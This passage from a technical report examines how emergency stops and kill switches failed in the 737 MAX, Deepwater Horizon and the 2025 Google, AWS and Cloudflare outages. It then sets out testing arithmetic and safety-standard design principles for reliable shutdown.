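France's BEA similarly objected that the report did not adequately examine the crew's performance, particularly before MCAS first activated. BEA's *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ* (2023) notes that Ethiopia had asked for its help. That request gives its criticism some weight, because the other two parties had more at stake. The United States had certified the aircraft, and the Ethiopian state owns the airline.

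The American argument about trim is physically sound, because a stabiliser already in the right position hardly needs a wheel to move it. But this means the stop was safe only for pilots who had first corrected most of the trim error while the column shook and the speed readings disagreed. The crew's handling made the wheel harder to turn, but they depended on the wheel because of Boeing's design. Investigators trying to prevent another accident had good reason to report both.

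### A stop on the seabed

The MAX's switches did cut the power, but much of the stop equipment on Deepwater Horizon was already faulty before anyone needed it. On 20 April 2010 the rig's crew was closing off the Macondo well, in the Gulf of Mexico, so that another vessel could produce oil from it later. Transocean owned the rig and BP was in charge of the well. Oil and gas escaped and exploded, killing 11 people and injuring 17, and a major oil spill followed. The most detailed study of the failed stop is *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB).

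A blowout preventer is a tall stack of valves fixed to the top of a well. At Macondo it stood on the seabed, and a wide pipe called the riser connected it to the rig. The narrower drillpipe ran down through the riser and the preventer into the well. The preventer could close the well in several ways:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Annular preventer | Squeezes a rubber ring around the drillpipe, or closes an open hole |
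| Pipe ram | Closes around the drillpipe and holds back more pressure |
| Blind shear ram | Cuts the drillpipe and seals the well |
| Casing shear ram | Cuts thicker pipe but does not seal |

The crew misinterpreted a pressure test, so they believed that cement had sealed the bottom of the well. The CSB's computer simulation suggests that oil and gas began to enter the well at about 8:51 p.m. The crew closed an annular preventer at about 9:43, but it leaked. At about 9:47 they closed at least one pipe ram, which sealed the well.

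The gas that had already passed the preventer kept moving up the riser, and the first explosions came at about 9:49. A blowout preventer has to close before gas gets above it, because after that the crew can only try to divert the gas. The rig's equipment could not handle that much gas.

### A button and an automatic backup

The crew had one more manual stop, the emergency disconnect. It was supposed to close the blind shear ram and release the riser, which would have let the rig move away from the well. Somebody pressed the button between 9:52 and 9:56, but nothing indicated that it worked. Its command had to travel down cables from the rig, and the CSB thought the explosion had probably cut them.

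The automatic backup, known as the deadman, was designed for that situation. Like an exchange's cancel-on-disconnect, it acted when it lost contact. It closed the blind shear ram if the power and signals from the rig failed, the preventer's two control units lost contact with each other, and hydraulic pressure from the rig disappeared, all at the same time.

The two control units were called the blue pod and the yellow pod. Each pod contained two small computers, each with its own 9-volt battery, and a 27-volt battery that both computers shared to power the valves. Any of the four computers should have been able to close the ram by itself.

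Investigators found missing, broken or wrongly connected wires in the blue pod. The CSB believes these faults falsely indicated that the rig's power and signals had failed. The pod therefore began checking for a loss of hydraulic pressure, and these checks drained the 27-volt battery some time before the accident. Both of the pod's computers needed that battery to open the valves.

The yellow pod had a fault in the valve that closed the blind shear ram at high pressure. An electric coil opened the valve by pulling up a plunger, and a second coil was there in case the first one failed. Somebody had crossed the wires, so that the two coils pulled against each other when both had power. One of the 9-volt batteries was also failing, and the cold of the seabed would have weakened it further. With that battery flat, only one coil received a command:

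| Wiring | 9-volt batteries | Coils working | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Both good | Two, pulling together | Opens |
| Correct | One flat | One | Opens |
| Crossed | Both good | Two, pulling against each other | Stays shut |
| Crossed | One flat | One | Opens |

The yellow pod probably worked that night because it had two faults, crossed wires on a valve and a bad 9-volt battery. If both of its batteries had been good, the crossed wires would probably have kept the valve shut, and the automatic stop would have failed altogether. The CSB tested this by crossing the wires on a similar valve, which stayed shut until the testers cut power to one coil.

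### The bent pipe

The shear ram's blades were designed to cut a pipe centered in the preventer. At Macondo the drillpipe had bent to one side. The blades missed part of the pipe, which the rest of the ram squeezed without cutting, so the ram could not close.

According to the CSB, the drillpipe most likely bent because the crew had succeeded in sealing the well around it. The pipe ram closed the space around the drillpipe, but pressure from the well could still rise inside the pipe. Above the ram, the pressure outside the pipe was falling as fluid escaped from the riser. No pipe is perfectly straight, and the outer side of any slight curve has more surface than the inner side. High pressure inside the pipe therefore pushes harder on the outer side and increases the curve until the pipe buckles.

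On this account, the deadman punctured a pipe full of pressurised oil and gas, and the well began to flow again minutes after the crew had stopped it. Other investigators had published different explanations, and the ram may instead have closed for the first time two days later, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered another emergency system. The CSB had test results that most of the earlier investigators lacked, but it could not rule out every alternative.

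The blind shear ram had been a doubtful safeguard for most of the project. Until the day of the accident, the crew had used 6⅝-inch drillpipe, which the manufacturer's 2007 guidance indicated the ram could not reliably cut, although it had cut such a pipe once, in 2003. Transocean's workaround was to cut the pipe with the casing shear ram and then close the blind shear ram, but the deadman could not carry out those two steps. If an explosion had triggered the deadman during that period, it might well have failed even with perfect wiring and a straight pipe.

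### Why nobody had noticed

A stop device is itself dormant in ordinary use, so its faults can stay hidden until an emergency. Crews tested the parts of the blowout preventer every week, but not the emergency system. The weekly test could close the blind shear ram on an empty hole using a low-pressure function with its own valve. The deadman used the high-pressure function, whose valve had the crossed wires. Before the accident, US rules did not require anyone to test that function, and they still did not in 2014.

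A study the regulator commissioned in 2003 had warned that deadman systems had almost no diagnostics, so the first sign of a dead battery would be the system failing when somebody needed it.

Some tests would have missed the faults. The crossed valve opened normally when testers powered each coil separately, and failed only when they powered both together, as the deadman would. Transocean's instructions for rebuilding these valves included a test with both coils. The valve had probably been rebuilt on the rig, but the company could find no record that anyone had tested it.

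Testing the whole deadman at once can also hide faults. An industry standard published after the accident called for crews to cut the power and hydraulic supply and see whether the ram closed. But the ram closes if any one of the four computers works, so a preventer with three failed computers would pass. The manufacturer's factory test was better because it ran each computer separately, both with the power cut first and with the hydraulics cut first. The CSB concluded that neither pod could have passed the factory test with the faults found after the accident.

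The CSB had seen a similar problem at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion in 2005 followed the overfilling of a process unit. Technicians had tested a high-level alarm every six months, typically by pushing its float up with a metal rod. The rod lifted the float every time, even though the float was defective and probably could not rise properly in liquid.

### How often to test

Engineers estimate how likely an idle safety device is to fail when needed with a simple formula. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, takes it from a functional-safety standard:

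average probability of failure on demand ≈ (rate of undetected dangerous failures × test interval) ÷ 2

If failures are rare, the chance that one occurs between two tests is about the failure rate multiplied by the interval. A failure is equally likely to occur early or late in the interval, so a device that fails stays broken for half the interval, on average, before the next test finds it. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, describe the result as the average fraction of the interval that the device is out of action.

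Suppose a shutdown valve develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, a rate of 0.02 a year:

Tested every year: 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, or 1 in 100

Tested every ten years: 0.02 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.1, or 1 in 10

The same valve is ten times as likely to be broken when needed if it is tested every ten years instead of every year. A Norwegian industry guideline cited by the CSB expects a blowout preventer's basic sealing functions to fail less than once in 100 attempts. This valve would be right at that limit with yearly tests and far above it with tests every ten years. The formula slightly overstates the risk at long intervals, and the exact figure for ten years is about 9.4%. It also applies only to devices that are needed no more than about once a year.

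A second, independent valve helps a great deal. *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), a paper from the control-system maker Yokogawa, gives the basic term for a pair's chance of failure as the failure rate times the test interval, squared and then divided by three. With a test every ten years, that is (0.02 × 10)² ÷ 3, or about 1 in 75. The paper adds another term for faults that affect both devices together, which would matter for two pods that both had wiring errors.

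Most tests also find only some of the possible faults. Cutting a real drillpipe can damage the shear ram, so crews normally test it on an empty hole, which does not show whether it would cut. Yokogawa's formula applies the test interval to the faults a test can find and the device's whole working life to the rest. If a yearly test could find 60% of the faults in the example, and the valve stayed in service for ten years, the result would be:

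(0.6 × 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2) + (0.4 × 0.02 × 10 ÷ 2) = 0.006 + 0.04 = 0.046

That is about 1 in 22. Testing every month would lower it only to about 1 in 25, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults the test cannot find. A test that could find more of those faults would help far more than testing more often.

The formula also assumes that devices start out healthy and fail at random, which is roughly true of batteries and seals. A valve with crossed wires is faulty from assembly. With both batteries good, its chance of failing is close to 100%, however often the crew tests it, until a test powers both coils at once and reveals the fault.

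## Google Cloud, Amazon and Cloudflare, 2025: outages in automated cloud control

In the spring of 2025, Google installed new quota-checking code across its cloud one region at a time, so that any fault would appear in one region before the code reached the others. The rollout revealed no fault because it never created the condition that would make the faulty part of the code run. Testing Deepwater Horizon's crossed valve one coil at a time had the same weakness. On 12 June the condition arose in Google's cloud, and the code crashed in every region.

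In two more outages that year, automation spread a mistake faster than anyone could react. On 19 October one Amazon program applied an outdated plan and another deleted it, which left a major database service without an address. On 5 December Cloudflare brought down part of its network by using a kill switch. Other businesses run their websites and apps on all three companies' systems, so the effects went well beyond the three companies. Each company wrote the main account of its own outage, with much more detail about the software than about what the staff were thinking. Outsiders can check few of the details.

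### Code that no rollout ran

Google's Service Control program decides whether to accept a request from a customer's software by checking that the sender has permission and has not used up its quota, the amount of a service that the customer may use. Each region, a group of data centres, has its own copy of the program and database of policies. A change to one database reaches the others almost instantly, because Google manages quotas worldwide.

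*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), on Ventrata's customer status page, reproduces Google's full incident report, which dates the new code to 29 May. The code added more quota checks and would run only when a policy called for them, which none did for two weeks. *Google Cloud outage analysis June 12 2025*, by the network monitoring company ThousandEyes, calls the code dormant. That is accurate, although Google had just written the code and meant to use it, whereas Knight had not used Power Peg for nine years.

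At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change that called for the new checks entered the database with some of its fields blank. Within seconds it had reached every region. Google did not publish the code, but a program like this one would fail in the same way:

```
policy = read_policy(customer)
extra = policy.extra_quota      # blank, so there is nothing here
if usage > extra.limit:         # looks for a limit inside nothing
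    refuse(request)
```

Programmers call this a null pointer error. The program follows a reference to data that does not exist, and it crashes unless its code handles that case. Each copy of Service Control then restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. Restarting could not fix the problem while the bad policy was still in the database.

A staged rollout finds a fault only if the faulty code runs during the rollout. If a function fails once in 1,000 runs and runs 100,000 times in the first region, engineers will see about 100 failures before they reach the second, but if it never runs, they will see none even after deploying it to 40 regions.

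Google said it would have caught the error in staging, its test environment, if it had put the code behind a feature flag. A flag would have let engineers turn the checks on for internal projects first. But the code ran only when a policy triggered it, so the flag would have exposed the error only if someone had also supplied a policy with missing values. If Google had fully enabled the flag before 12 June without trying such a policy, the same blank fields would have crashed the same servers. Google also promised to roll out policy data gradually, which addresses the problem more directly. The bad policy would have crashed one region first, giving engineers time to keep it out of the others.

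### A red button that needed its own rollout

Google had shipped the code with a "red button", a kill switch that turned off the part of the program serving the new policies, and the button worked. The first four times below come from the full incident report, and the last two from the short report that Google (2025) published the next day.

| Time from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 min | Engineers are working on the incident |
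| 10 min | They have found the cause and are putting the red button in place |
| 25 min | The button is ready to roll out |
| 40 min | The rollout is complete and regions are recovering |
| About 2 h | Every region except us-central1 has recovered |
| 3 h | Google declares the incident over |

Google's engineers found the cause in ten minutes, while Knight's staff spent most of 45 minutes looking for theirs. The outage continued for another half hour while the engineers took 15 minutes to prepare the stop button and 15 more to roll it out, although the bad policy had spread in seconds. Google did not explain why the button took so long to prepare when it had come with the code. If staff could have used it as soon as they knew the cause, the time to stop would have fallen from 40 minutes to about 25.

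Google didn't post its first notice to customers until about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had taken down the system that publishes such notices. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. Virtual machines that were already running were unaffected.

### Servers that came back together

The largest regions recovered last because their servers all restarted at once. Each copy of Service Control had to read the policy database as it started, and in us-central1 these reads overloaded the database. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours 40 minutes according to the later report, or three hours according to the earlier one.

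Suppose 3,000 servers restart together, and each sends one request to a database that can answer 500 a second. The database would need six seconds to answer them all. But if each request times out after two seconds and the server retries, the database has answered only 1,000 by then. It takes the next four seconds to process the other 2,000 requests, which have already timed out, and meanwhile the retries expire in the queue. From then on, the database runs at full capacity but processes only expired requests.

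The usual remedy is randomised exponential backoff, which Service Control lacked. After a failure, each server waits for a random time before asking again, and the maximum wait doubles after each further failure. If the 3,000 servers spread their requests over one second, the database receives 3,000 a second. Lengthening that period to two, four and then eight seconds cuts the rate to 1,500, 750 and finally 375 a second, a rate the database can handle.

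Google's engineers had to limit by hand how many copies could restart at a time and send some of the traffic to other databases. The red button had stopped the fault 40 minutes into the outage, but recovery in us-central1 took about two hours more.

### An outdated plan at Amazon

Many Amazon Web Services (AWS) products depend on DynamoDB, a database service. To reach it, software looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, and gets the numerical address of a load balancer. Load balancers are machines that distribute incoming traffic, and DynamoDB has hundreds of them in each region. AWS constantly changes the DNS records as it adds machines or steers traffic away from faulty ones, so it automates nearly all of this work.

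AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* describes two kinds of program that manage DynamoDB's DNS records. A Planner periodically writes a new plan listing the load balancers and the share of traffic each should get. Three Enactors, in separate groups of data centres, each apply the latest plan. One Enactor would be enough, but AWS runs three so that the system keeps working if one or two fail.

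An Enactor checked only once, before it started applying a plan, that the plan was newer than the one in force. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor fell far behind after making this check. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained why in a talk (machine-made transcript in Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). The Enactors took turns using a lock that only one could hold at a time. This one failed to get the lock several times in a row and waited after each failure. This kind of backoff would have helped Google's servers, but here it left the Enactor with a plan far older than the designers had considered.

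The plan numbers in this simplified version are illustrative.

| Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in force |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms that plan 110 is newer than 109, then waits | | 109 |
| Still waiting | Applies newer plans, up to 145 | 145 |
| Applies plan 110 | Starts deleting plans much older than 145 | 110 |
| | Deletes plan 110 | None |

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, the DNS record for DynamoDB in northern Virginia became empty. DNS was still working normally, so it answered every query for that record without an error but returned no addresses.

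The slow Enactor's check was correct at first but out of date by the time the Enactor acted on it. If the Enactor had repeated the check in the same step as the update, it would have rejected plan 110. Old data caused the outage. Both Enactors were running functions that they ran all day, so removing every unused function would not have prevented it.

The fault was a timing error, like the Therac-25's race condition, and was just as hard to find by testing. Howard said a test of one part of the program might run a million times without producing the sequence. Afterwards his team built a mathematical model that could work through the system's possible states. They found with it that the original design was correct and that the code had departed from it in small details over the years.

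### A rollback feature that blocked the repair

The next Enactor would normally have soon replaced the empty record, because the Planner was still writing plans. A feature meant for emergencies prevented this. Whenever an Enactor applied a new plan, it also saved a pointer to the previous one so that operators could return to it quickly, and the system accepted either both changes or neither. There was now no previous plan to point to, and the code could not handle its absence, so no Enactor could apply a new plan.

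AWS's written summary had mentioned only an "inconsistent state". In *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), a post on Surfing Complexity, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein praised the talk for explaining the failure in more detail. As with Ariane 5, a program in daily use contained code to handle an error that had never occurred before, and that code did more harm than the error itself.

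Engineers now had to repair the record themselves, but many of their repair tools depended on an Enactor, and they fixed some of these tools before they fixed the record. The DynamoDB team had avoided a similar dependence with its locks. Other AWS services keep such locks in DynamoDB, but the DynamoDB team kept its own in the directory so that the Enactors could work while DynamoDB was down.

The engineers identified the cause at 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after the outage began. Hundreds of alarms had gone off, and they overlooked the one that pointed directly to the cause. The records also had long machine-generated names that were hard for tired people to tell apart. The engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as their systems discarded stored copies of the empty answer.

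### Freezing the automation

The same race could have occurred in any region, so AWS turned off its Planners and Enactors worldwide. According to Kazuya's transcript, it finished at 5:38 a.m. Pacific time, nearly six hours after the outage started. By then the engineers knew there was a race but not exactly how it happened. Unlike Knight's staff, they stopped the system first and investigated afterwards.

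Stopping the automation did little harm because the system had a good safe state. When no new plan arrives, the addresses stay as they are and customers keep connecting. AWS could not add machines automatically during the stop, but it installs capacity well before it needs it. The stop would have been riskier if a group of data centres had partly failed that week, since the automation also moves traffic away from such failures. AWS kept the automation off until it had fixed the race condition and checked the fix against the model. The automation was running again everywhere by 28 October.

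In northern Virginia, the disruption continued after the addresses were restored. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each of its physical servers and renews it every few minutes. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the night, and EC2 would not start new virtual machines on a server without one. From 2:25 it tried to renew huge numbers of leases at once, which took so long that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, much as requests had in Google's us-central1 region. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that managed the leases, which cleared their queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again, but further backlogs delayed EC2's full recovery until 1:50 p.m.

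One of these backlogs set off an automatic safeguard. Amazon's Network Load Balancers stop sending traffic to equipment that fails a health check. That morning, new virtual machines were entering service before their network settings reached them, so healthy equipment alternately failed and passed its checks, and the automatic failover withdrew capacity that customers needed. Engineers restored the capacity by disabling the failover at 9:36. AWS said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer could withdraw. Limiting an automatic stop mechanism like this is sensible wherever a false alarm can remove healthy equipment.

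### A kill switch on the wrong kind of rule

Cloudflare relays requests between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. In early December 2025 it was protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Its filter held up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for inspection, and Cloudflare began raising this limit to 1 megabyte. During the gradual rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned off its rules with a kill switch, as Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day.

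Cloudflare had used this kill switch successfully several times and had a written procedure, which the engineers followed. But they had never applied it to a rule whose action was "execute". Most rules do something to a request directly, such as blocking or logging it. An "execute" rule runs a second set of rules and collects their results. The program worked roughly like this:

```
if the kill switch is on for this rule:
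    skip the rule               # creates no place for results
else:
    run the rule

# later, when gathering the results
if rule.action == "execute":
    rule.execute.results = find_results()
```

The kill switch did what its designers intended, and the program skipped the rule. But the rule still had the action "execute", so the later lines went on to fill in its results. The place for those results, `rule.execute`, did not exist, because only a rule that ran would have created it. The program stopped with an error and the visitor did not get the website. One more condition would have avoided this:

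```
if rule.action == "execute" and rule.execute exists:
```

The bug had been in the program for many years. It could not show up in ordinary traffic, because "execute" rules normally ran and created the missing object. It had not shown up in earlier uses of the kill switch because those involved other kinds of rule. Testing the kill switch once on an "execute" rule should have exposed it.

The error affected customers who were on an older version of Cloudflare's software and used its standard protective rules. They accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic. The error did not affect customers on the newer version, in which Cloudflare had rewritten the same function in Rust, a programming language with stricter checks.

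The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within a minute. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later. Deciding on the reversal and making it therefore took 21 of the 25 minutes. Cloudflare had identified the problem soon after the change. *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan the company published two weeks later, explains that its security controls had kept staff from tools they needed.

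Hochstein strongly supports kill switches, but notes in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) that every safety feature makes a system more complicated and adds new ways for it to fail.

### Fast settings and slow code

Cloudflare sent the larger memory limit and the kill switch to its servers by different routes. New software went first to the company's own employees, then to free customers and then to growing shares of the rest, and monitoring could automatically reverse the release at any stage. Settings went through a system called Quicksilver, which had no such stages and reached 90% of the company's servers within seconds. On 18 November, a faulty update to Cloudflare's bot detection, also sent out instantly, had disrupted the network for about two hours and ten minutes.

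Speed is valuable to a security company because attackers may start using a flaw soon after they learn of it. It matters even more for a kill switch, because the harm continues until the command arrives. But if a faulty command reaches every server in seconds, it affects all of them before anyone can see what it did to the first few.

A rough calculation shows when caution is worthwhile. On 5 December the loss of 28% of traffic for 25 minutes was equivalent to losing all traffic for 7 minutes:

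28% × 25 minutes = 7 minutes

Suppose Cloudflare had tried the switch on 1% of its servers and waited five minutes. Its alerts would probably have caught the error there, and even if those servers had failed for 25 minutes, the loss would have been about four seconds of all traffic. Waiting has a price too. If a fault is already disrupting 28% of traffic, and the kill switch would cure it, a five-minute trial costs:

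28% × 5 minutes = 1.4 minutes

In such an emergency, sending the kill switch command in stages adds a delay of 1.4 minutes every time and saves about 7 minutes when the switch itself is faulty. It saves time overall only if the switch causes an outage of that size in more than about one use in five. Hardly anyone would keep a kill switch that failed so often, so it makes sense to send the command everywhere at once.

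But on 5 December the testing tool was not harming anyone, and Cloudflare could have turned it off gradually over an hour with no downside. The engineers did not need the speed of an emergency mechanism for this routine maintenance, but they used one and took on its risk. In its repair plan, Cloudflare wrote that near-instant changes were useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

Howard described a similar imbalance at Amazon, where most new address plans reflected routine changes in capacity or traffic and could have taken hours. The system sent them all out quickly because a few were urgent. He thought the race condition would never have surfaced with fewer plans. AWS considered separate routes for routine and urgent changes but had not decided, because an urgent route that isn't used every day might fail when it is needed.

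### Letting traffic through after an error

On 5 December Cloudflare's software failed closed, meaning it blocked requests it could not finish checking. The company announced that when a setting was corrupt or out of range, its critical systems would instead return to a known good one or pass traffic on without the check. Google made the same choice for the quota checks in Service Control.

Failing open keeps websites available but makes them less secure. Suppose a site gets 1,000 requests a second and one in every 1,000 is an attack. In 25 minutes it receives 1.5 million requests. A filter that fails closed would block 1,498,500 legitimate requests in that time, while one that fails open would admit 1,500 attacks. The owner of a news site would probably accept the attacks, especially if the site had other defences. A bank might not, because one successful attack could do it more harm than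 25 minutes offline. Attackers might also learn to trigger the error on purpose to switch off the filter. Cloudflare expected to let customers choose between failing open and failing closed in some services.

Whether Service Control should fail open also depends on which check has failed. If it stops enforcing quotas for an hour, some customers use more than their share, but if it stops checking permissions, anyone might gain access. Google planned to divide the program into separate parts, which would let it fail open on quotas but not on permissions.

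A system can fail open only if it detects the failure. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an internal account system if that system did not respond properly. During the October outage, the account system kept responding, but with invalid data. The site accepted the data and locked out legitimate customers for nearly three hours.

### Cloudflare's repairs

Cloudflare set a deadline of the end of March 2026 to roll out settings in monitored stages, improve how its systems reacted to errors and give staff better emergency access. One of these improvements caused an outage before that deadline.

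*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that some customers have Cloudflare announce their blocks of internet addresses to the rest of the network. Staff removed these blocks by hand when a customer asked. Engineers wanted to replace this risky manual work with an automatic task that would look up the blocks awaiting removal in a database and delete them. The task sent the label `pending_delete` without a value. The database program treated the empty value as a missing label and returned every block, and the task began deleting them all.

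This time the damage spread gradually. The task ran for 50 minutes before an engineer found it and shut it down. In that time it withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, and at that rate it would have withdrawn the rest in another two and a half hours. An instant change could have withdrawn all of them before anybody noticed. But stopping the task did not restore the blocks, and some had also lost the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's services. Staff restored the last of them more than four hours later.

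Tuber and Trumic promised a circuit breaker that would halt unusually fast or broad changes. A breaker set to trip after 50 withdrawals in ten minutes would have stopped this task in a little over two minutes.

Cloudflare announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that the programme was complete on 1 May 2026, a month after its deadline. Teams now put settings into packages, and a new system called Snapstone releases them in stages, monitors them and automatically withdraws them if errors rise. The company also gave staff backup ways into 18 key services during an outage, and more than 200 people practised using them in a drill on 7 April.

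Cloudflare also changed its approach to failing open. Where possible, its systems now "fail stale": they reject a setting they cannot read and keep using the last one that worked. They fail open or closed only if no working setting is available, and engineers have decided case by case which is better. Failing stale is less of a security risk than failing open, because a filter using its previous settings still blocks most of what it blocked before. Failing stale would have helped with the bot-detection failure in November. It would have done less on 5 December, when the new setting was readable and the fault was in the code that acted on it. A staged release protects better against that kind of fault.

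The company said the finished work would have avoided both outages. This is plausible for the December outage, because the company said Snapstone can release the kind of setting involved in stages. But it said only that settings go out gradually "in most cases", and did not say whether an urgent kill switch can still skip the stages.

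## Design principles for reliable shutdown

Cloudflare's kill switch failed the first time engineers used it on an "execute" rule. Standards for aircraft software, factory machines and chemical plants deal with hidden faults of this kind, and software engineers have developed their own methods. None of the standards covers order routers, but most of the reasoning applies.

### Deleting old code

The surest way to keep dormant code from running is to delete it. A firm that may want the code again can archive a copy and leave the code out of the program it installs. NASA tells engineers to remove such code themselves and not rely on the compiler. They should also remove test code before release.

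Some idle code should stay in the system. NASA's *Dead Code Exclusion*, a design principle for flight software, lists checks for inputs that should never occur as an example of code that may never run. Such a check on the horizontal bias would probably have saved the first Ariane 5. Another example is a test command that plants errors in a computer's memory, which is useful in a laboratory but hazardous in orbit. NASA asks engineers to describe what each unused piece does and compare the risks of keeping it and removing it. They must also record why anything they keep will not endanger the mission.

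Deleting dormant code is itself risky, especially shortly before a launch, when engineers may have no time to retest everything. This is the main objection to deletion, and it can justify waiting but not keeping the code for ever, because programmers continue to change the program around it. Such a change is how Knight's Power Peg lost its counter two years after the firm stopped using it. A firm can also schedule a deletion for when staff are watching and the previous version is ready, whereas dormant code can start at a time the firm did not choose.

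Deleting in stages reduces the risk:

1. Search for anything that calls the old function, and log every call to it in live use for long enough to include rare events such as the end of a quarter.
2. Replace the function with a stub, a few lines that do nothing except raise an alarm.
3. If the alarm stays silent, delete the stub and repeat the tests.
4. Add any replacement function in a later release.

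The last step makes a rollback safer. Knight meant to delete Power Peg and add its new function in the same update, so removing the update brought Power Peg back. If Knight had deleted Power Peg in one release and added the new function in the next, undoing the second release would have left a program with neither function. But a firm that waits three months after each of the first two steps needs at least six months to remove a function, and the function can still run for the first three.

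### What DO-178C requires

Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, engineers trace code to written requirements and base their tests on those requirements. They then measure which code the tests ran. If the tests ran 9,940 of a program's 10,000 statements, the engineers have to explain the other 60. NASA gives four possible explanations: a missing requirement, a missing test, code the software doesn't need, and deactivated code meant for another configuration.

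The standard recommends removing dead code, then analysing the effect of the removal and what needs retesting, according to *Seven Roadblocks to 100% Structural Coverage*, a paper from Rapita Systems, which makes testing tools. Power Peg could still run, so it would have come under the broader term "extraneous code", which covers any code without a requirement.

Deactivated code may stay, on conditions that *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a comparison of the standard's two latest editions, describes:

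- The code must trace to a requirement, which shows that someone meant to include it.
- The developer must identify it in the project's plans and explain how the design will keep it from starting by accident.
- The design must include a mechanism that does this.
- Engineers must develop the code as carefully as the rest of the program. They may relax this only for code that is not supposed to run in any configuration.

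The older edition left most of this until the program was being assembled and tested, when design changes are expensive. Under the new edition, a manufacturer that cites years of trouble-free service as evidence must also consider whether some of the code was inactive during those years.

All this takes a lot of work, and DO-178C requires measuring untested code only for its three most critical software levels. A trading firm could adopt the easiest part by listing the code its tests never run and asking someone to account for each item.

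### Flags and versions

A flag's value should keep one meaning permanently. When a firm retires a function, it can mark the value as retired and have every program reject orders that carry it. The main drawback is that messages run out of space for new flags. One byte holds eight yes-or-no flags, so a firm that adds one flag a year fills the byte in eight years and then has to change the message format everywhere. It also helps to include a version number in each message and have servers reject versions they do not recognise. If the old software on Knight's eighth server had included that check, the server would have rejected the flagged orders.

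Each flag also needs a named owner and an expiry date. Once the date passes, an automatic test can block the next release until the owner removes the flag or justifies keeping it. Without this pressure, flags stay in the code for a long time, as in Kubernetes, where their median lifetime is two years. Reaching the expiry date should never change the flag's setting on a live system, because that could start code nobody has run for months. A permanent kill switch needs a test date instead of an expiry date.

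To confirm that every server runs the same version of a program, a firm can have each one calculate a fingerprint, a short number computed from the whole program, which changes if any part of the program changes. A controller compares the fingerprints with an approved list and sends no orders to a server whose fingerprint does not match. This would have caught Knight's eighth server before the market opened. The check has to cover every machine that receives orders. If it used the installer's list, a server missing from that list would get neither the new version nor the check.

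During a staged release, servers deliberately run different versions, so the controller must temporarily accept both and send orders that need the new function only to servers that have it. The fingerprint should also cover settings, because they can change how the same program behaves.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The middle column below follows Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, and the last column gives a rough equivalent for an order router.

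| Category | Machine | Order router |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power immediately | Disconnect from the exchange |
| 1 | Stop under control, then cut the power | Cancel resting orders, then disconnect |
| 2 | Stop under control and keep the power on | Stop sending orders but stay connected |

A category 0 stop depends least on the machine's controls, but it is not always the fastest. A heavy saw blade might coast for 40 seconds after a category 0 stop cuts the power, while a category 1 stop could use the motor to brake it in 4 seconds, as long as the motor and its controls still worked.

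A category 2 stop suits short interruptions. It leaves a robot arm's drives powered, according to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 for emergencies, presumably because a machine that still has power can move again.

Designers choose a stop category by assessing each machine's risks. The cut-out switches on the Boeing 737 MAX worked like a category 0 stop. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 needed something closer to category 1, which would have brought the stabiliser back to a safe position before cutting its power.

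### The rules for an emergency stop

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), covers the emergency stops on most machines. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must always be available and override every other function. The stop must not disable other protection, such as fire suppression or a device that frees a trapped person. Some equipment may therefore need to keep its power, such as a magnetic chuck, which would drop the workpiece without it.

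Once someone has pressed the stop button, the machine must stay stopped until a person resets it, and restarting it must require a separate command. The Therac-25 used one key for both resetting and restarting, so an operator who wanted to clear a pause also turned on the beam.

ISO also requires that the operator be able to press the button without having to consider the consequences. Designers must work out beforehand how the machine can stop without creating new dangers. This is easier for a factory press than for a market maker with a half-finished hedge. The standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

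iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a catalogue summary of the standard, says that each emergency stop button covers a defined area, which may be one section, a whole machine or a group of machines. A larger area makes it less likely that someone will press the wrong button, but each press interrupts more work. ISO does not accept the button as a substitute for guards and other safeguards, since a person may be too slow or too far away to press it in time.

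### Keeping the stop separate

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to chemical plants, refineries and similar sites. Both call for safety functions to be independent of the ordinary control system, so that one fault cannot cause a dangerous event and also disable the protection against it. If a safety function shares parts with the control system, engineers must show that this does not undermine the safety function, which can mean building the shared parts to the stricter requirements that apply to safety functions.

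A small overlap can remove most of the benefit. Suppose a control system goes dangerously wrong once in ten years and its shutdown system fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both occur together about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that one control failure in ten also disables the shutdown system, perhaps because they share a sensor:

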